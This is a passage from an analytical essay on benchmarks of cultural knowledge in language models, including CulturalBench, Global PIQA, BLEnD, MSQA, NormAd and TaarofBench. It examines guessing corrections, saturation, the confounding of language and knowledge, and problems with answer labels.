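A simple correction makes scores from different formats easier to compare. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $k$ of the questions and guesses blindly among $m$ options on the rest. Its expected score is $p = k + (1-k)/m$, so

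$$k = \frac{p - 1/m}{1 - 1/m}$$

In Lingala, the best model results on Global PIQA were 92% on the parallel split, which has four options per question, and 72% on the non-parallel split, which has two. Correcting for guessing lowers these to 89% and 44%, so the gap grows from 20 points to 45. In Ekpeye, the best results were 33% on the parallel split and 65% on the non-parallel one, which correspond to knowing about 11% and 30% of the answers, so the gap shrinks from 32 points to about 19.

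But models can sometimes guess better than chance. Chiu and colleagues wrote a simple program that ignored the question and picked the option most closely associated with the country's name. It scored 40.4% on CulturalBench-Easy, where chance would give 25%. Two multiple-choice tests could therefore give similar results partly because models can guess by association on both.

Chiu and colleagues made CulturalBench-Hard to reduce the problem. They split each four-option question into four separate prompts. One gives the question about reserving seats in Singapore with the answer "tissue", another gives it with "book", and the model must reply true or false each time. It gets credit for the question only if all four judgements are right. The chance scores for the two versions are

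$$\frac{1}{4} = 25\% \qquad\text{and}\qquad \left(\frac{1}{2}\right)^4 = \frac{1}{16} = 6.25\%$$

The second figure is for a guesser who says "true" half the time. On the 1,554 questions with exactly one correct option, a guesser who says "true" a quarter of the time would do better, getting about 10.5% right.

OpenAI's o1, the best of the 29 models tested, fell from 89.6% on the easy version to 61.4% on the hard one. The scoring rule alone could account for much of that drop. If a model is right on each judgement with probability $a$, and its errors are independent, it gets all four judgements on a question right with probability $a^4$. A score of 61.4% then requires $a$ to be about 88.5%, close to o1's score on the easy version. This figure is rough because errors on the same question are probably related, but a model can get most judgements right and still score low on the hard version.

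Humans scored 92.4% on both versions, presumably because the annotators saw all four options together. Chiu and colleagues also kept only questions with an answer that at least four of five annotators chose, which almost guarantees a high human score.

Models scored an average of 20.9% on the 142 questions with more than one correct option and 49.6% on the others. For example, both chopsticks and spoons could be correct answers to a question about which utensils Chinese people usually use. Chiu and colleagues attribute the gap to models' tendency to settle on the most typical answer. The word "usually" may also explain some of the difficulty, since it's unclear how often people must use spoons for that answer to be correct. But people scored only 6.1 points lower on these questions than on the others, so vagueness is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

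Even a limit on the length of the reply can change the results. When Romanou and colleagues let GPT-4o write up to 512 tokens (words or parts of words) instead of 50, its average score on INCLUDE rose by 3.1 points. In Uzbek it rose by 17.2 points, because the model tended to explain the background before answering. A researcher who used only the shorter limit would have underestimated what the model knew about Uzbekistan.

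### High averages and persistent gaps

A test has discriminative power if it separates models that differ in the ability it measures. It loses this power when scores cluster near the maximum, which researchers call saturation.

Global-MMLU-Lite, a smaller version with 200 sensitive and 200 agnostic questions per language, is close to that point. In late November 2026, three Google models led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *Global-MMLU-Lite Benchmark* page: Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview (93.2%), Gemini 3 Flash Preview (92.7%) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (92.2%). First and third place differ by about four of the 400 questions in each language, too few to support a choice between them.

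The closed systems tested on Global PIQA in 2026 included GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some of these closed systems averaged over 90% on both the parallel and non-parallel questions, but on the parallel questions even the best of them scored 68 points lower in its worst language than in its best. Gemma 4 31B, the strongest open-weight model tested, scored 88.1% on European languages and 60.5% on sub-Saharan African languages. In 12 languages, no model reached 90% on the non-parallel questions.

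The benchmark's creators argue that this variation shows it is not saturated. That seems right for languages such as Idoma, where the best parallel score was 37%, but less convincing for widely used languages. With 100 items, a score of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points, so the test can reveal a serious weakness in one language but can't rank two strong models in Spanish.

CultureScope was nearly saturated from the start. Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, scored 83% on the English questions about Spanish culture, and Liu and colleagues later found a median of about 90% among the models they tested. Some of the remaining differences between models may have little to do with knowledge. On questions in Chinese about Chinese culture, the 7B and 14B versions of Qwen2.5 scored 82.7% and 87.1%, but the 32B version scored only 58.6%. Zhang and colleagues do not explain the drop,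 but a problem with the format or scoring of the 32B model's answers is a more likely cause than less knowledge of Chinese culture.

Liu and colleagues tried to make SuperBLEnD better at distinguishing between models by adding plausible wrong options and having a language model reword the questions. They compared three models on the 16 original cultures before and after these changes.

| Model | Original BLEnD questions | SuperBLEnD |
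|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 78.06% | 57.25% |
| Qwen3-235B | 72.57% | 68.06% |
| GPT-5-chat | 78.45% | 70.38% |

The small Qwen model beat the much larger one on the original questions but lost to it on the new ones. Liu and colleagues conclude that the original format allowed shortcuts and that the new version better measures cultural reasoning. The first conclusion is plausible, given how well the country-name program did on CulturalBench. The second doesn't follow, because they changed the options and the wording together, and more complicated wording would lower a small model's score even if it had the relevant knowledge. They also treat the return of the "expected" order as a sign of validity, but this assumes that the larger model has more knowledge of everyday culture, which the test was supposed to measure.

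Branco and colleagues wanted to separate models specialised in a culture from models that are not. In line with that aim, the larger Gervásio led Llama by 14 points on Tuguesice-PT but by only 1.7 points on the Portuguese version of BLEnD. A 14-point gap on 327 questions is too large to be chance.

The same comparison between smaller versions of the two models gives little support. Gervásio 8B scored 11.3% and Llama 8B 9.8%. This 1.5-point gap could easily be chance and is close to the 1.3-point gap on BLEnD. With an instruction to assume a Portuguese context, the smaller Llama scored higher than Gervásio, as the larger one had. Sabiá 7B, a model for Brazilian Portuguese, came last with 8.0%, but it was also the smallest model and came last on BLEnD, so its result does not show that the test distinguishes Portuguese from Brazilian culture.

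### Confidence, repetition and search in MSQA

MSQA still leaves plenty of room for improvement. Chen and colleagues put each question to 21 models in its original language, five times per model, and had Gemini 3.1 Pro decide whether each reply contained the right answer. Their main score combines $C$, the percentage of all replies that were correct, with $A$, the percentage correct when the model attempted an answer:

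$$F = \frac{2CA}{C + A}$$

The formula penalises a model for wrong answers and for declining to answer. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with 68.7, followed by GPT-5.5 with 55.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 with 52.8.

Gemini may have benefited from judging the answers, including its own, and from a filter for easy questions that relied on competing models. Chen and colleagues tried each candidate question on GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and ByteDance's Doubao, and flagged it for revision or replacement if the models answered it correctly too often. Later models from the same three families may share some of the knowledge gaps that this filter selected for. These effects alone probably don't explain Gemini's 13-point lead, but they make its exact size unreliable.

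The single score also doesn't show how models differ in caution. Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest rate of giving no definite answer (38.8%) and the lowest rate of wrong answers (21.7%). It scored 49.0, below the older Opus 4.6, but someone who wanted to avoid false information might prefer the newer model. Its score of 11.3 on the Chinese questions may also reflect refusals as much as ignorance.

Chen and colleagues also asked models how confident they were. They sorted the answers into ten bands $B_k$ by stated confidence and computed the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the number of answers in each band:

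$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{k=1}^{10} \frac{|B_k|}{n}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_k) - \text{conf}(B_k)\bigr|$$

If a model gives 100 answers with 95% confidence and 40 are right, the gap between confidence and accuracy for that band is 55 points. Most models were right only 20% to 50% of the time when their stated confidence was above 90%. GPT-5.2 had the smallest overall error, at 34.1 points, compared with 39.1 for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 68.2 for Qwen3-Next. The filter probably exaggerates this overconfidence, because it removes questions that models answer correctly, which leaves a larger share on which they are confidently wrong. Still, on questions this hard, a user would learn little from asking a model how sure it is.

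Repeating a question can also change the answer. The researchers sampled up to 32 replies per question and scored the best and the worst of them. Gemini scored far higher on its best replies than on a single reply, and much lower on its worst. Even a model that is usually wrong can get a high best score. If it has a 10% chance of being right on each independent attempt, it has a $1 - 0.9^{32}$, or about 97%, chance of being right at least once in 32 attempts. Someone who already knew the answer could pick out the correct reply, but an ordinary user sees only one reply and can't tell whether it is correct.

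Although the test consists of documented facts, web search raised the scores of GPT-5.2 and Doubao 2.0 Lite by only four to five points and left DeepSeek-V3.2 at 18.5%. Chen and colleagues suggest that search engines index many local sources poorly and that models sometimes fail to use a relevant passage when they get one. The experiment used a single search system and only some of the models, excluding Gemini. DeepSeek-V3.2 answered 39.0% correctly in the main test, so the questions or conditions must have been different.

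Other results suggest that extra information does not reliably improve a model's answers. In the 2026 BLEnD competition, the top-ranked short-answer system used retrieval but only matched a plain model's average. Zhang and colleagues found that adding a few relevant cultural facts to a CultureScope prompt could make a model's answers worse, and that scores improved only once the prompt contained enough of them.

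## How much of a low score is due to the language of the question?

Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers 41% of BLEnD's questions about Ethiopia correctly in English but only 4% in Amharic. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* (Soegeng, Sutanto and Nguyen, 2026) reported these scores as the baseline for a training experiment. The model's bigger problem is its Amharic, so the Amharic score alone greatly understates what it knows about daily life in Ethiopia. An English score can also understate a model's knowledge, because the model may have learned some facts from local-language text and fail to recall them in English.

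A low score can reflect missing knowledge, weak language skills or both. These two causes are confounded, meaning they vary together, so the score alone can't show which one is responsible.

### The same questions in two languages

The simplest check is to ask the same questions about a place in English and in the local language. BLEnD allows this for 14 places. Myung and colleagues found that models did better in the local language when it was Spanish or Chinese, which have plenty of training text, but better in English when it was Azerbaijani, Sundanese or Amharic, which have much less. Scores on North Korea were poor in both languages but slightly better in Korean, so weak Korean is unlikely to be the main reason for the low scores.

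The crossover point between English and the local language depends on the model. *Disentangling Language and Culture for Evaluating Multilingual Large Language Models* (Ying, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested eight models on BLEnD's questions. On average, the models scored 15.7 points higher in the local language than in English for Indonesia and 8.8 points higher for China, but about one point lower for Iran. In the tests by Soegeng and colleagues, however, Llama 3.1 8B did slightly better in English for both China and Indonesia.

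The 2026 BLEnD competition provides newer scores. Ousidhoum and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 13 of the added places in both languages, using short-answer questions.

| Place | Local language | English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | 66.4% | 54.0% | +12.4 |
| France | 78.6% | 67.4% | +11.2 |
| Saudi Arabia | 61.4% | 54.4% | +7.0 |
| Egypt | 64.6% | 58.2% | +6.4 |
| Taiwan | 63.4% | 57.4% | +6.0 |
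| Philippines (Tagalog) | 64.4% | 61.2% | +3.2 |
| Bulgaria | 60.2% | 57.0% | +3.2 |
| Sweden | 61.6% | 59.0% | +2.6 |
| Basque Country (Basque) | 46.0% | 53.6% | −7.6 |
| Ecuador | 53.2% | 61.2% | −8.0 |
| Sri Lanka (Tamil) | 38.6% | 47.4% | −8.8 |
| Morocco (Arabic) | 31.2% | 43.4% | −12.2 |
| Ireland (Irish) | 41.0% | 60.0% | −19.0 |

The pattern broadly matches the one in BLEnD, although differences of two or three points could be due to chance. Ireland is a clear case of a language problem. A competing team, K-NLPers, scored about 55% in both Irish and English, so the questions in Irish are not inherently harder to answer or score.

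Poor Spanish doesn't explain GPT-4.1's result on Ecuador, since the model did well in Spanish elsewhere. The other leading systems all scored higher on Ecuador in Spanish than in English, which points to a quirk of GPT-4.1 or its prompt. The Moroccan result is also odd, because the organisers adapted the same Modern Standard Arabic questions for Egypt, Morocco and Saudi Arabia, so GPT-4.1 presumably understood the Moroccan ones about as well as the others. The scoring may be the cause. If Moroccans answered with words from Moroccan Arabic, an exact-match scorer would reject the standard Arabic equivalents.

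### Adding a control

Comparing a model's scores in two languages shows only the net effect of language. A model might recall local facts more easily in the local language but also misread more of the questions, and these effects could cancel out. Researchers can separate them with a two-by-two design, which varies both the language of the question and the culture it concerns.

Ying and colleagues built such a test by translating BLEnD's 500 questions about the United States into six other languages, so they could compare cultures within one language. When they asked in Spanish, Llama 3 8B scored 58.9% on Spain and 74.5% on the United States. Weak Spanish can't explain that gap, because both sets of questions were in Spanish. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had almost no gap, scoring 81.0% on Spain and 82.0% on the United States.

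Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, instead used culture-neutral questions as the control, taking 2,058 per language from Global-MMLU. They took the culture-specific questions from local exams and similar sources in 13 languages, and native speakers checked that each one required local knowledge. They compared how each of 79 models performed in English and in the local language on both sets of questions.

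Raw percentages would be hard to compare because the two halves differ in difficulty. The researchers therefore used a Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing, which estimates a model's ability $\theta$ and a question's difficulty $b$ from the pattern of right and wrong answers:

$$P(\text{correct}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}$$

Each model gets a separate ability estimate for each half of the test in each language. The method assumes that a question is equally difficult in both languages, so its difficulty $b$ cancels when the English estimate is subtracted from the local-language one. This subtraction gives a gap in log-odds, which is negative when the model did better in English.

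For Telugu and Nepali, the languages with the fewest resources in the study, the average gap was −1.22 on neutral questions and −0.27 on culture-specific ones. To see what this means, take a neutral question and a culture-specific one that a model has a 75% chance of answering correctly in English. The average gaps imply these chances:

| Type of question | In English | In Telugu or Nepali |
|---|---|---|
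| Culture-neutral | 75% | 47% |
| Culture-specific | 75% | 70% |

The first row shows the effect of weaker language skills. If switching languages had the same effect on the culture-specific question, the chance of a correct answer would also fall to 47%. It falls only to 70%, so something about the local language makes up for most of the loss. Zhang, Fei and colleagues call this advantage the knowledge gap and calculate it by subtracting the first row's gap from the gap on the culture-specific question: −0.27 − (−1.22) = 0.95.

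In the main results, every model did better on the neutral questions in English than in any of the 13 local languages. On the culture-specific questions, models did clearly better in the local language for Chinese and French, but as well or better in English for most of the others. After correction, however, the knowledge gap favoured the local language in 98% of model-language combinations. Four proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, did better in most of the local languages even without the correction. The researchers conclude that weak local-language results often come from limited proficiency rather than missing cultural knowledge.

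The design probably exaggerates the local advantage, because translation ran in opposite directions in the two halves. The neutral questions began in English, and the culture-specific ones began in the local language. Suppose that weaker proficiency costs a model $p$ in the local language, that local facts are easier to recall there by $a$, and that any translated question costs $t$. Then

$$\text{neutral gap} = -p - t, \qquad \text{culture-specific gap} = -p + a + t$$

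and subtracting the first from the second gives $a + 2t$. Native speakers rated the English translations, and the researchers kept only the good ones, which should make $t$ small. But a model may also have seen an exam in its original wording during training, which would have the same effect as a translation cost. This could explain part of another result, that Chinese-made models had a knowledge gap in Chinese 0.70 larger than other models did.

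A positive knowledge gap also does not measure how much a model knows overall, since a model that does badly in both languages could still have one. The study used only multiple-choice questions, had only 73 culture-specific items in Japanese, and excluded any model that scored 35% or less on any part. Its conclusion is therefore weakest for the models and languages with the most serious problems.

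### Facts that do not carry over

A model that had learned a fact independently of any language could state it in every language it can use. Tanwar, Chatterjee and colleagues (2025), in *Do You Know About My Nation?*, tested this with XNationQA, which covers nine countries, including Japan, India, Mexico and the United Kingdom. They collected 1,760 items from English Wikipedia's lists of wars, national leaders, national parks and UNESCO sites. Each item has a multiple-choice question with four phrasings in each of seven languages, for a total of 49,280 questions. One question asks where in China the Wuyi Mountains National Park is (Fujian).

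The researchers measured transfer between languages in two ways. A model covers a fact in a language if it answers at least three of the four phrasings correctly. If $C_l$ is the set of facts covered in language $l$, total coverage is

$$TC = \frac{|\bigcap_l C_l|}{|\bigcup_l C_l|}$$

This score is the number of facts a model covers in every language, divided by the number it covers in at least one. A model that can locate 100 parks in at least one language but only 40 in all seven would score 40%.

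Smooth coverage gives partial credit. For each fact, the researchers divide the share of correct answers in the model's worst language by the share in its best, then average the results over all the facts. If a model gets all four phrasings right in English, its best language, and two right in Hindi, its worst, that fact contributes 0.5.

Mixtral 8x7B, one of the eight main models, had a total coverage of 72% for monuments across English, German, Spanish and Russian, but only 2% across all seven languages. Total coverage tends to fall with more languages, but that alone can't account for such a drop. Mixtral's accuracy on monuments was 93% in English and 20% in Hindi, which is below chance.

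GPT-4 did much better, with a total coverage of 63% for monuments and 28% for leaders' birth years. These figures are not comparable with the others, because the researchers saved money by asking GPT-4 only one question per fact and language, so a single lucky guess was enough to count a fact as covered. With four options and seven languages, a model that guessed every time would get 87% of the facts right in at least one language. GPT-4's low score for leaders may therefore reflect lucky guesses in some languages as much as knowledge it could not carry over to the rest.

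Tanwar and colleagues also found that models did better in Western languages but not consistently better on Western countries. Averaged over the seven languages, GPT-4 scored 96% on Indian monuments and 80% on German ones. They conclude that knowledge of a country can be separate from skill in its language. However, GPT-4 did unusually badly on German monuments when the questions were in Russian, which lowered the German average and makes the example less clear.

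Models usually scored best in English on XNationQA, even for facts about countries where few people speak it. The two benchmarks cover different material, which may explain why this result seems to conflict with BLEnD's crossover. XNationQA's facts come from English Wikipedia and were translated into the other languages by software, while BLEnD's answers describe habits that local people seldom write about in English. The better language for a question probably depends on which language people have written the answer in.

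### Moving knowledge from one language to another

Soegeng and colleagues suspected that models hold cultural knowledge in local languages that they fail to use in English. They tried to transfer it by training Llama 3.1 8B on its own answers. The model wrote questions about different cultures, Google Translate put each one into the local language, and the model answered every question several times in both languages. They treated the language with the more consistent answers as the stronger one, chose the most typical answer in that language and translated it into the other. The training target was this translation, along with a critique of one of the model's answers in the weaker language.

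After training, the model's average on BLEnD's English questions rose from 53.6% to 58.9%, without any new facts from people or a stronger model. The local-language average barely changed, from 45.7% to 45.9%. That average includes the American and British questions, which are in English, and without them it fell slightly.

The results for Spain are consistent with the model having knowledge that it wasn't using in English. Before training, it scored 62.9% in Spanish and 52.7% in English, and training raised the English score to 61.6%. But its English score on Ethiopia also rose by four points, and its Amharic was too weak to account for much of that gain. Scores on the United Kingdom and the United States rose too, although the researchers had left questions for English-speaking countries out of the cultural training data. Some of the improvement must have had another cause, such as the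 model getting better at answering short questions in general.

In another test, the researchers chose the training answers at random instead of by consistency, and the English average still rose to 55.9%. Choosing by consistency added about three more points, which is the better estimate of what the method itself contributed. This extra gain doesn't prove that local-language knowledge helped, because the more consistent answers could also have been in English.

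Transfer in the other direction failed. The model could answer 41% of the Ethiopian questions in English, but its Amharic score fell from 4.2% to 1.7%. A user who writes in Amharic therefore gets little help from what the model knows in English. Soegeng and colleagues blame a shortage of training examples in low-resource languages.

### Does better language ability bring closer values?

A model could be fluent in Danish and know a lot about Denmark but still express values more typical of Americans. In *Multilingual != Multicultural*, Rystrøm, Kirk and Hale (2025) investigated whether models with better language skills also match local values more closely. They measured cultural alignment as agreement with the combined results of the World Values Survey, a repeated international survey of values and beliefs, and its European counterpart.

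One study tested three of Google's Gemma 2 models and three OpenAI models, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4o, in Danish, Dutch, English and Portuguese. It measured language ability by each model's average score on existing benchmarks in the language. To measure alignment, it asked the model to imagine how a group of random people would answer a survey question on a topic, without telling the model which country they were from. GPT-3.5 Turbo then labelled each imagined answer as for or against. The alignment score is the rank correlation, across topics, between the share of imagined answers in favour and the share of real respondents in favour.

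Among the Gemma models, greater language ability was associated with closer alignment in all four languages. The OpenAI models showed this relationship only in English. For them, it was not statistically significant in Danish or Portuguese, and it was negative in Dutch. Five of the six models matched American values better than Dutch ones when they answered in Dutch, but none showed this bias in Portuguese.

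The result is often cited as a warning against assuming that fluency brings cultural alignment, and it supports that warning. It does not show that language ability is irrelevant, since the Gemma results suggest that it matters. Rystrøm and colleagues suggest that better language skills may help up to a threshold, after which other aspects of training matter more. Each family had only three models, so each trend covers only three levels of ability, and the models in a family differed in much more than language.

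A low alignment score may also partly reflect random variation, because a model with unstable answers can't correlate strongly with any population. A model's self-consistency, meaning how similar its answers were when the researchers repeated a topic, predicted alignment better than language ability did. The models were less consistent than repeated samples of real respondents.

### What a benchmark needs to report

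A benchmark should report scores for the same local questions in both the local language and English, so that readers can separate the effect of language from a lack of knowledge. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, reports this comparison as the "mother tongue effect", the local-language score minus the English one. It also reports a "locality effect", the difference between scores on questions translated from English and questions written by local people, which shows how far a translated test would over- or underestimate a model's local knowledge.

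Asking culture-neutral questions in both languages would show how much a model's score drops because of language alone. Ideally, half of each question set would be written first in English and half in the local language, so that any loss from translation affects both languages equally. The benchmark should also report who translated the questions and how often human readers disagree with the automatic scores in each language. Otherwise, a strict scorer could make a model's Moroccan Arabic look worse than it is.

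Average scores don't show whether a model gets the same questions right in both languages. A model that scores 50% in each may answer the same half of the questions correctly in both, or a different half. A benchmark should therefore count how many questions a model gets right in both languages, only in the local language, only in English, and in neither. *INCLUDE-2.0* (2026) reports results this way for regional exam questions. It labels a question "knowledge-dark" if a group of 23 models scored no better than chance on it in either language. These questions cluster in particular countries, which is better evidence of missing knowledge than a low local-language score. A wrong answer key could produce the same result, so local experts should check the answers before developers try to teach models the missing facts.

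## How do benchmarks test judgements about social norms?

In a norm benchmark, a model reads about what someone did and judges whether it was acceptable, as in the item about the wedding guest with the boxed toaster. The model needs knowledge of the local custom, and it has to decide whether the custom covers this case and whether the person followed it. *NormAd* (Rao, Yerukola and colleagues, 2025) tests models with different amounts of help on this task. The corrected release of its dataset, NormAd-ETI, has 2,615 short stories about etiquette in 75 countries, each labelled acceptable, unacceptable or neither.

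### One story at three levels of context

Rao and colleagues started from the Cultural Atlas, an online guide to national customs. They used GPT-4 to turn its passages on basic etiquette, meals, visits and gifts into a specific rule, a more abstract value behind the rule, and a story of up to five sentences in which someone follows or breaks the rule. The stories leave out nationalities, places and customs, so a model has to get the cultural context from the rest of the prompt.

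In one story, Alice confirms a time with her host but arrives ten minutes late. The correct label is "unacceptable". The model gets the story with each of these contexts in turn:

| Level | Context in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Rule | Plan ahead and arrive within the agreed time |
| Country and value | United Kingdom; respect for the host's time |
| Country only | United Kingdom |

Each time, the model must answer yes, no or neither to whether Alice's conduct was acceptable. When it is given the rule, it mostly needs to read carefully. When it is given the country and value, it has to work out how punctual a considerate guest in Britain would be. When it is given only the country, it has to supply the rule itself.

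*When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant*, the 2026 audit of NormAd, includes two models' answers to this item. Mistral-7B, a small open model, rejected Alice's lateness when the prompt gave the rule or the value, but accepted it when the prompt gave only the country. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 accepted it at all three levels. Accepting it looks like a mistake when the prompt gives the rule, but is debatable when the prompt gives only the country, Britain, where many hosts would probably not mind a ten-minute delay.

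People who saw the rule chose the correct label 95.6% of the time. Local annotators in China, India and South Korea were given the country and value, and their majority answers were correct 91.6% of the time, although they judged only 12 stories per country. The best models in the original tests, all now outdated, scored 59–63% with the country and value and 51–56% with the country alone. Rao and colleagues have no human score for the country alone, so it is unknown how well local people would do on that version.

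### Why "neither" asks for two decisions

A "neither" item pairs a story with an unrelated rule. The rule comes from a country in a different cluster of the Inglehart–Welzel map, which uses World Values Survey data to group countries by their values. For example, GPT-4 wrote a story for Austria in which Maria arrives early for a visit, greets her host warmly and thanks her before leaving. In the prompt, the story appears with Peru as the country and a rule about wearing neat clothes. The correct answer is "neither", because a rule about clothes has no bearing on how Maria greeted her host.

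This makes sense only when the model can see the rule. At the country level, the prompt contains just Maria's story and the word "Peru". Another item names Egypt and describes Sarah, who greets everyone present before sitting down. A reader couldn't tell from the two prompts why Sarah's polite greeting is labelled "acceptable" and Maria's "neither".

GPT-5.6 answered Maria's item correctly when it saw the rule. Its answer changed to "yes" when it was given Peru and a value about personal presentation, and to "no" when it was given only Peru. The "no" might still reflect some knowledge, since Maria arrived early, which can embarrass a host in places where guests usually come late.

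To answer the three-way question, a model must therefore decide whether the norm applies to the action and, if so, whether the action follows it. The prompt asks only whether the action is acceptable and does not explain "neither", which a model could reasonably take to mean "borderline". In the original tests, the best models recognised only 42% of the "neither" items even when given the rule, compared with 98% for people. Rao and colleagues suspected overconfidence and a tendency to agree, but the unexplained option may also have lowered the models' scores.

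The labels also limit what the total score can show. The corrected release has 943 acceptable, 875 unacceptable and 797 "neither" items. A model that judged every acceptable and unacceptable story correctly, but never answered "neither", would score

$$\frac{943 + 875}{2{,}615} = \frac{1{,}818}{2{,}615} \approx 69.5\%$$

Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash came close to this at the country level. It scored 65.3% overall but recognised none of the "neither" items, so it got about 94% of the other stories right. Someone who saw only the total would conclude that the model misjudges a third of social situations.

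### Testing the two decisions separately

The auditors ran seven models: GPT-5.6, Gemini 3.8 Flash and five small open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. They first repeated the original test, then asked about applicability and conformity separately. For applicability, the models judged only whether the rule, or the country's norms, had any bearing on the action. For conformity, they answered yes or no on whether the action conformed, using the 1,818 stories for which the rule applied.

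They scored both sets of answers with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

For applicability, sensitivity is the share of "neither" items for which the model correctly answers that the norm does not apply. Specificity is the share of the other items for which it correctly answers that the norm does apply. A model that answers perfectly gets a J of 1, and one that guesses or always gives the same answer gets about 0.

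Mistral-7B's results show why the correction is necessary. At the country level, it correctly classified about 86% of the "neither" items as cases where the norms did not apply, but it also classified 91% of the other items that way, so its J was −0.05. For conformity, J similarly combines the model's accuracy on acceptable and unacceptable conduct.

The averages for the seven models were as follows.

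| Context | Accuracy on the original question | "Neither" items recognised | Applicability (J) | Conformity (J) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.784 | 0.470 | 0.629 | 0.876 |
| Country and value | 0.612 | 0.141 | 0.237 | 0.679 |
| Country only | 0.546 | 0.048 | 0.045 | 0.534 |

Both abilities appear to decline as the context shrinks, but accuracy on applicability falls almost to chance. The auditors conclude that errors about applicability account for most of the drop in overall accuracy. The "neither" items make up 30.5% of the test, and recognition of them fell by 42 points, which explains about 13 points of the 24-point overall drop. The other 11 points come from mistakes about conduct, mostly violations that models accepted when the context no longer included the rule.

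The near-zero applicability score of 0.045 is better evidence about the test than about the models, and it doesn't show that models lose an ability when the rule disappears. Peru presumably has norms about greeting a host, so "the country's norms apply" is a sensible answer to Maria's item, although the answer key counts it as wrong. The auditors accept that the question has no determinate answer under the country prompt.

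When the prompt states the rule, clearer wording solves much of the problem. Adding one sentence that defined "neither" raised recognition of stories with that answer from 47% to 80%, but lowered accuracy on the other stories from 92% to 79%. Defining all three answers worked better, with 73% recognition and 93% accuracy on the other stories, which would raise the overall score from about 78% to 87%. Some of this gain may come from telling the model that it can answer "neither", because a vague sentence that did not define the term still raised recognition to 66%. When the prompt gave only a country, defining all three answers raised recognition to just 8%.

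The applicability question also worked differently for small and frontier models. A rule about punctuality applies to guests whether they arrive late or on time, so a model should call it irrelevant equally often in both cases. With the rule visible, the rates for GPT-5.6 and Gemini differed by at most one percentage point between broken and followed rules. The small models called the rule irrelevant 38 points more often, on average, when someone had broken it. They seem to have mistaken broken rules for rules that didn't apply, so their applicability scores partly measure whether people followed the rule, which is a failure of discriminant validity.

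Asking one small model, Gemma-4B, to write a short rationale before answering cut this gap from 56 points to 15, but the two runs also used different software. The auditors suspect that the gap reflects a limitation of small models, but they tested only two frontier models, which differ from the small ones in training and reasoning as well as size. They also studied a single dataset and collected no new human labels, so the results may not carry over to other norm tests.

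### What NormAd still measures well

NormAd is a reasonable test of whether a model can apply a stated norm. Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 92.8% when given the rule, and GPT-5.6 scored 89.5%. Clearer definitions would make this version of the test more useful.

The conformity scores are also informative at the country level because they leave out the "neither" items. GPT-5.6 accepted 3% of violations when given the rule but 40% when given only the country. Gemini accepted 8% when given only the country. The two models differed even more on 22 gift-giving violations in Latin America, of which GPT-5.6 accepted 19 and Gemini one. GPT-5.6 could apply stated rules, so either it hadn't learned these rules or it tended not to condemn anyone without being given one.

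A model's answer can differ from the answer key and still be right, because the key relies on one guide, which Rao and colleagues acknowledge covers only the dominant customs of each country. When people checked a sample of the labels against the stories and rules, their majority answer matched the label 87% of the time. Like CulturalBench, the test is only in English.

NormAd is less suitable for comparing regions. In the original tests, the strongest models did better on English-speaking countries than on the African-Islamic cluster. The auditors found a smaller difference at the country level, 55% against 50%, with overlapping error ranges. These averages weight the three labels equally, so a third of each region's score comes from "neither" items. The prompts for these items are always about somewhere other than the country GPT-4 wrote the story for.

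### Taarof and the difference between polite and appropriate

A model can judge other people's manners correctly and still behave impolitely itself. In *We Politely Insist*, Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues (2025) test behaviour more directly with TaarofBench, 450 role-play scenes all about taarof, a Persian custom of ritual politeness in which, for instance, people turn down an offer at first while the other person insists. When an Iranian taxi driver tells a passenger to be his guest this time, the passenger should insist on paying.

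The model plays one of the people in each scene and writes a reply. Taarof is appropriate in 70% of the scenes and out of place in the rest. For example, an employee whose boss offers coffee should decline at first, but a chief executive whose employee has brought a traditional tea to a meeting should accept it, because refusing could seem disrespectful. GPT-4 checks each reply against an expected behaviour taken from academic and cultural sources. Its judgements matched human ones on 94% of a sample of 50.

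Gohari Sadr and colleagues also presented 30 of the scenes to 33 people. The five models they tested, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, are now old.

| Who replied | Taarof expected | Taarof out of place |
|---|---|---|
| Native Persian speakers | 81.8% | 90.9% |
| Heritage speakers | 60.0% | 87.3% |
| Non-Iranians | 42.3% | 81.8% |
| Five models | 34–42% | 76–93% |

The separate scores matter here for the same reason as in NormAd. A model that performed taarof flawlessly where it was expected, but also performed it everywhere else, would score 70% overall, more than the best tested model's 56.2%. It would still offend the employee in the tea example.

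Much of the low performance was due to the prompt's language. DeepSeek V3 rose from 36.6% to 68.6% on the taarof scenes when the researchers translated them into Persian, and GPT-4o gained 33 points. The English scenes already mentioned Iran, so the models could have recognised the setting. They evidently knew more about taarof than their English replies showed.

A reply can be polite in the ordinary sense and still violate taarof, for example by warmly accepting the free taxi ride. An automatic classifier rated 84.5% of Llama 3's replies as polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of them met the expectation in scenes that called for taarof.

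Some models behaved correctly for bad reasons. In one scene, a woman offers to pay for a restaurant meal. GPT-4o insisted on paying, as taarof requires, but explained that the man customarily covers the bill, although the prompt had not given the model's character a gender. GPT-4o also met expectations more often when replying to a woman (43.6%) than to a man (30.9%), which suggests that gender stereotypes produced some of its correct answers. A scorer that checks only whether the model insisted can't detect the influence of these stereotypes.

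Branco and colleagues object that TaarofBench covers one specific type of interaction, while cultural alignment involves far more. The objection is fair if someone presents the score as a measure of alignment with Iranian culture. But the narrow scope is useful for testing taarof itself, because a developer can see exactly which behaviour went wrong.

### Open-ended advice from Denmark

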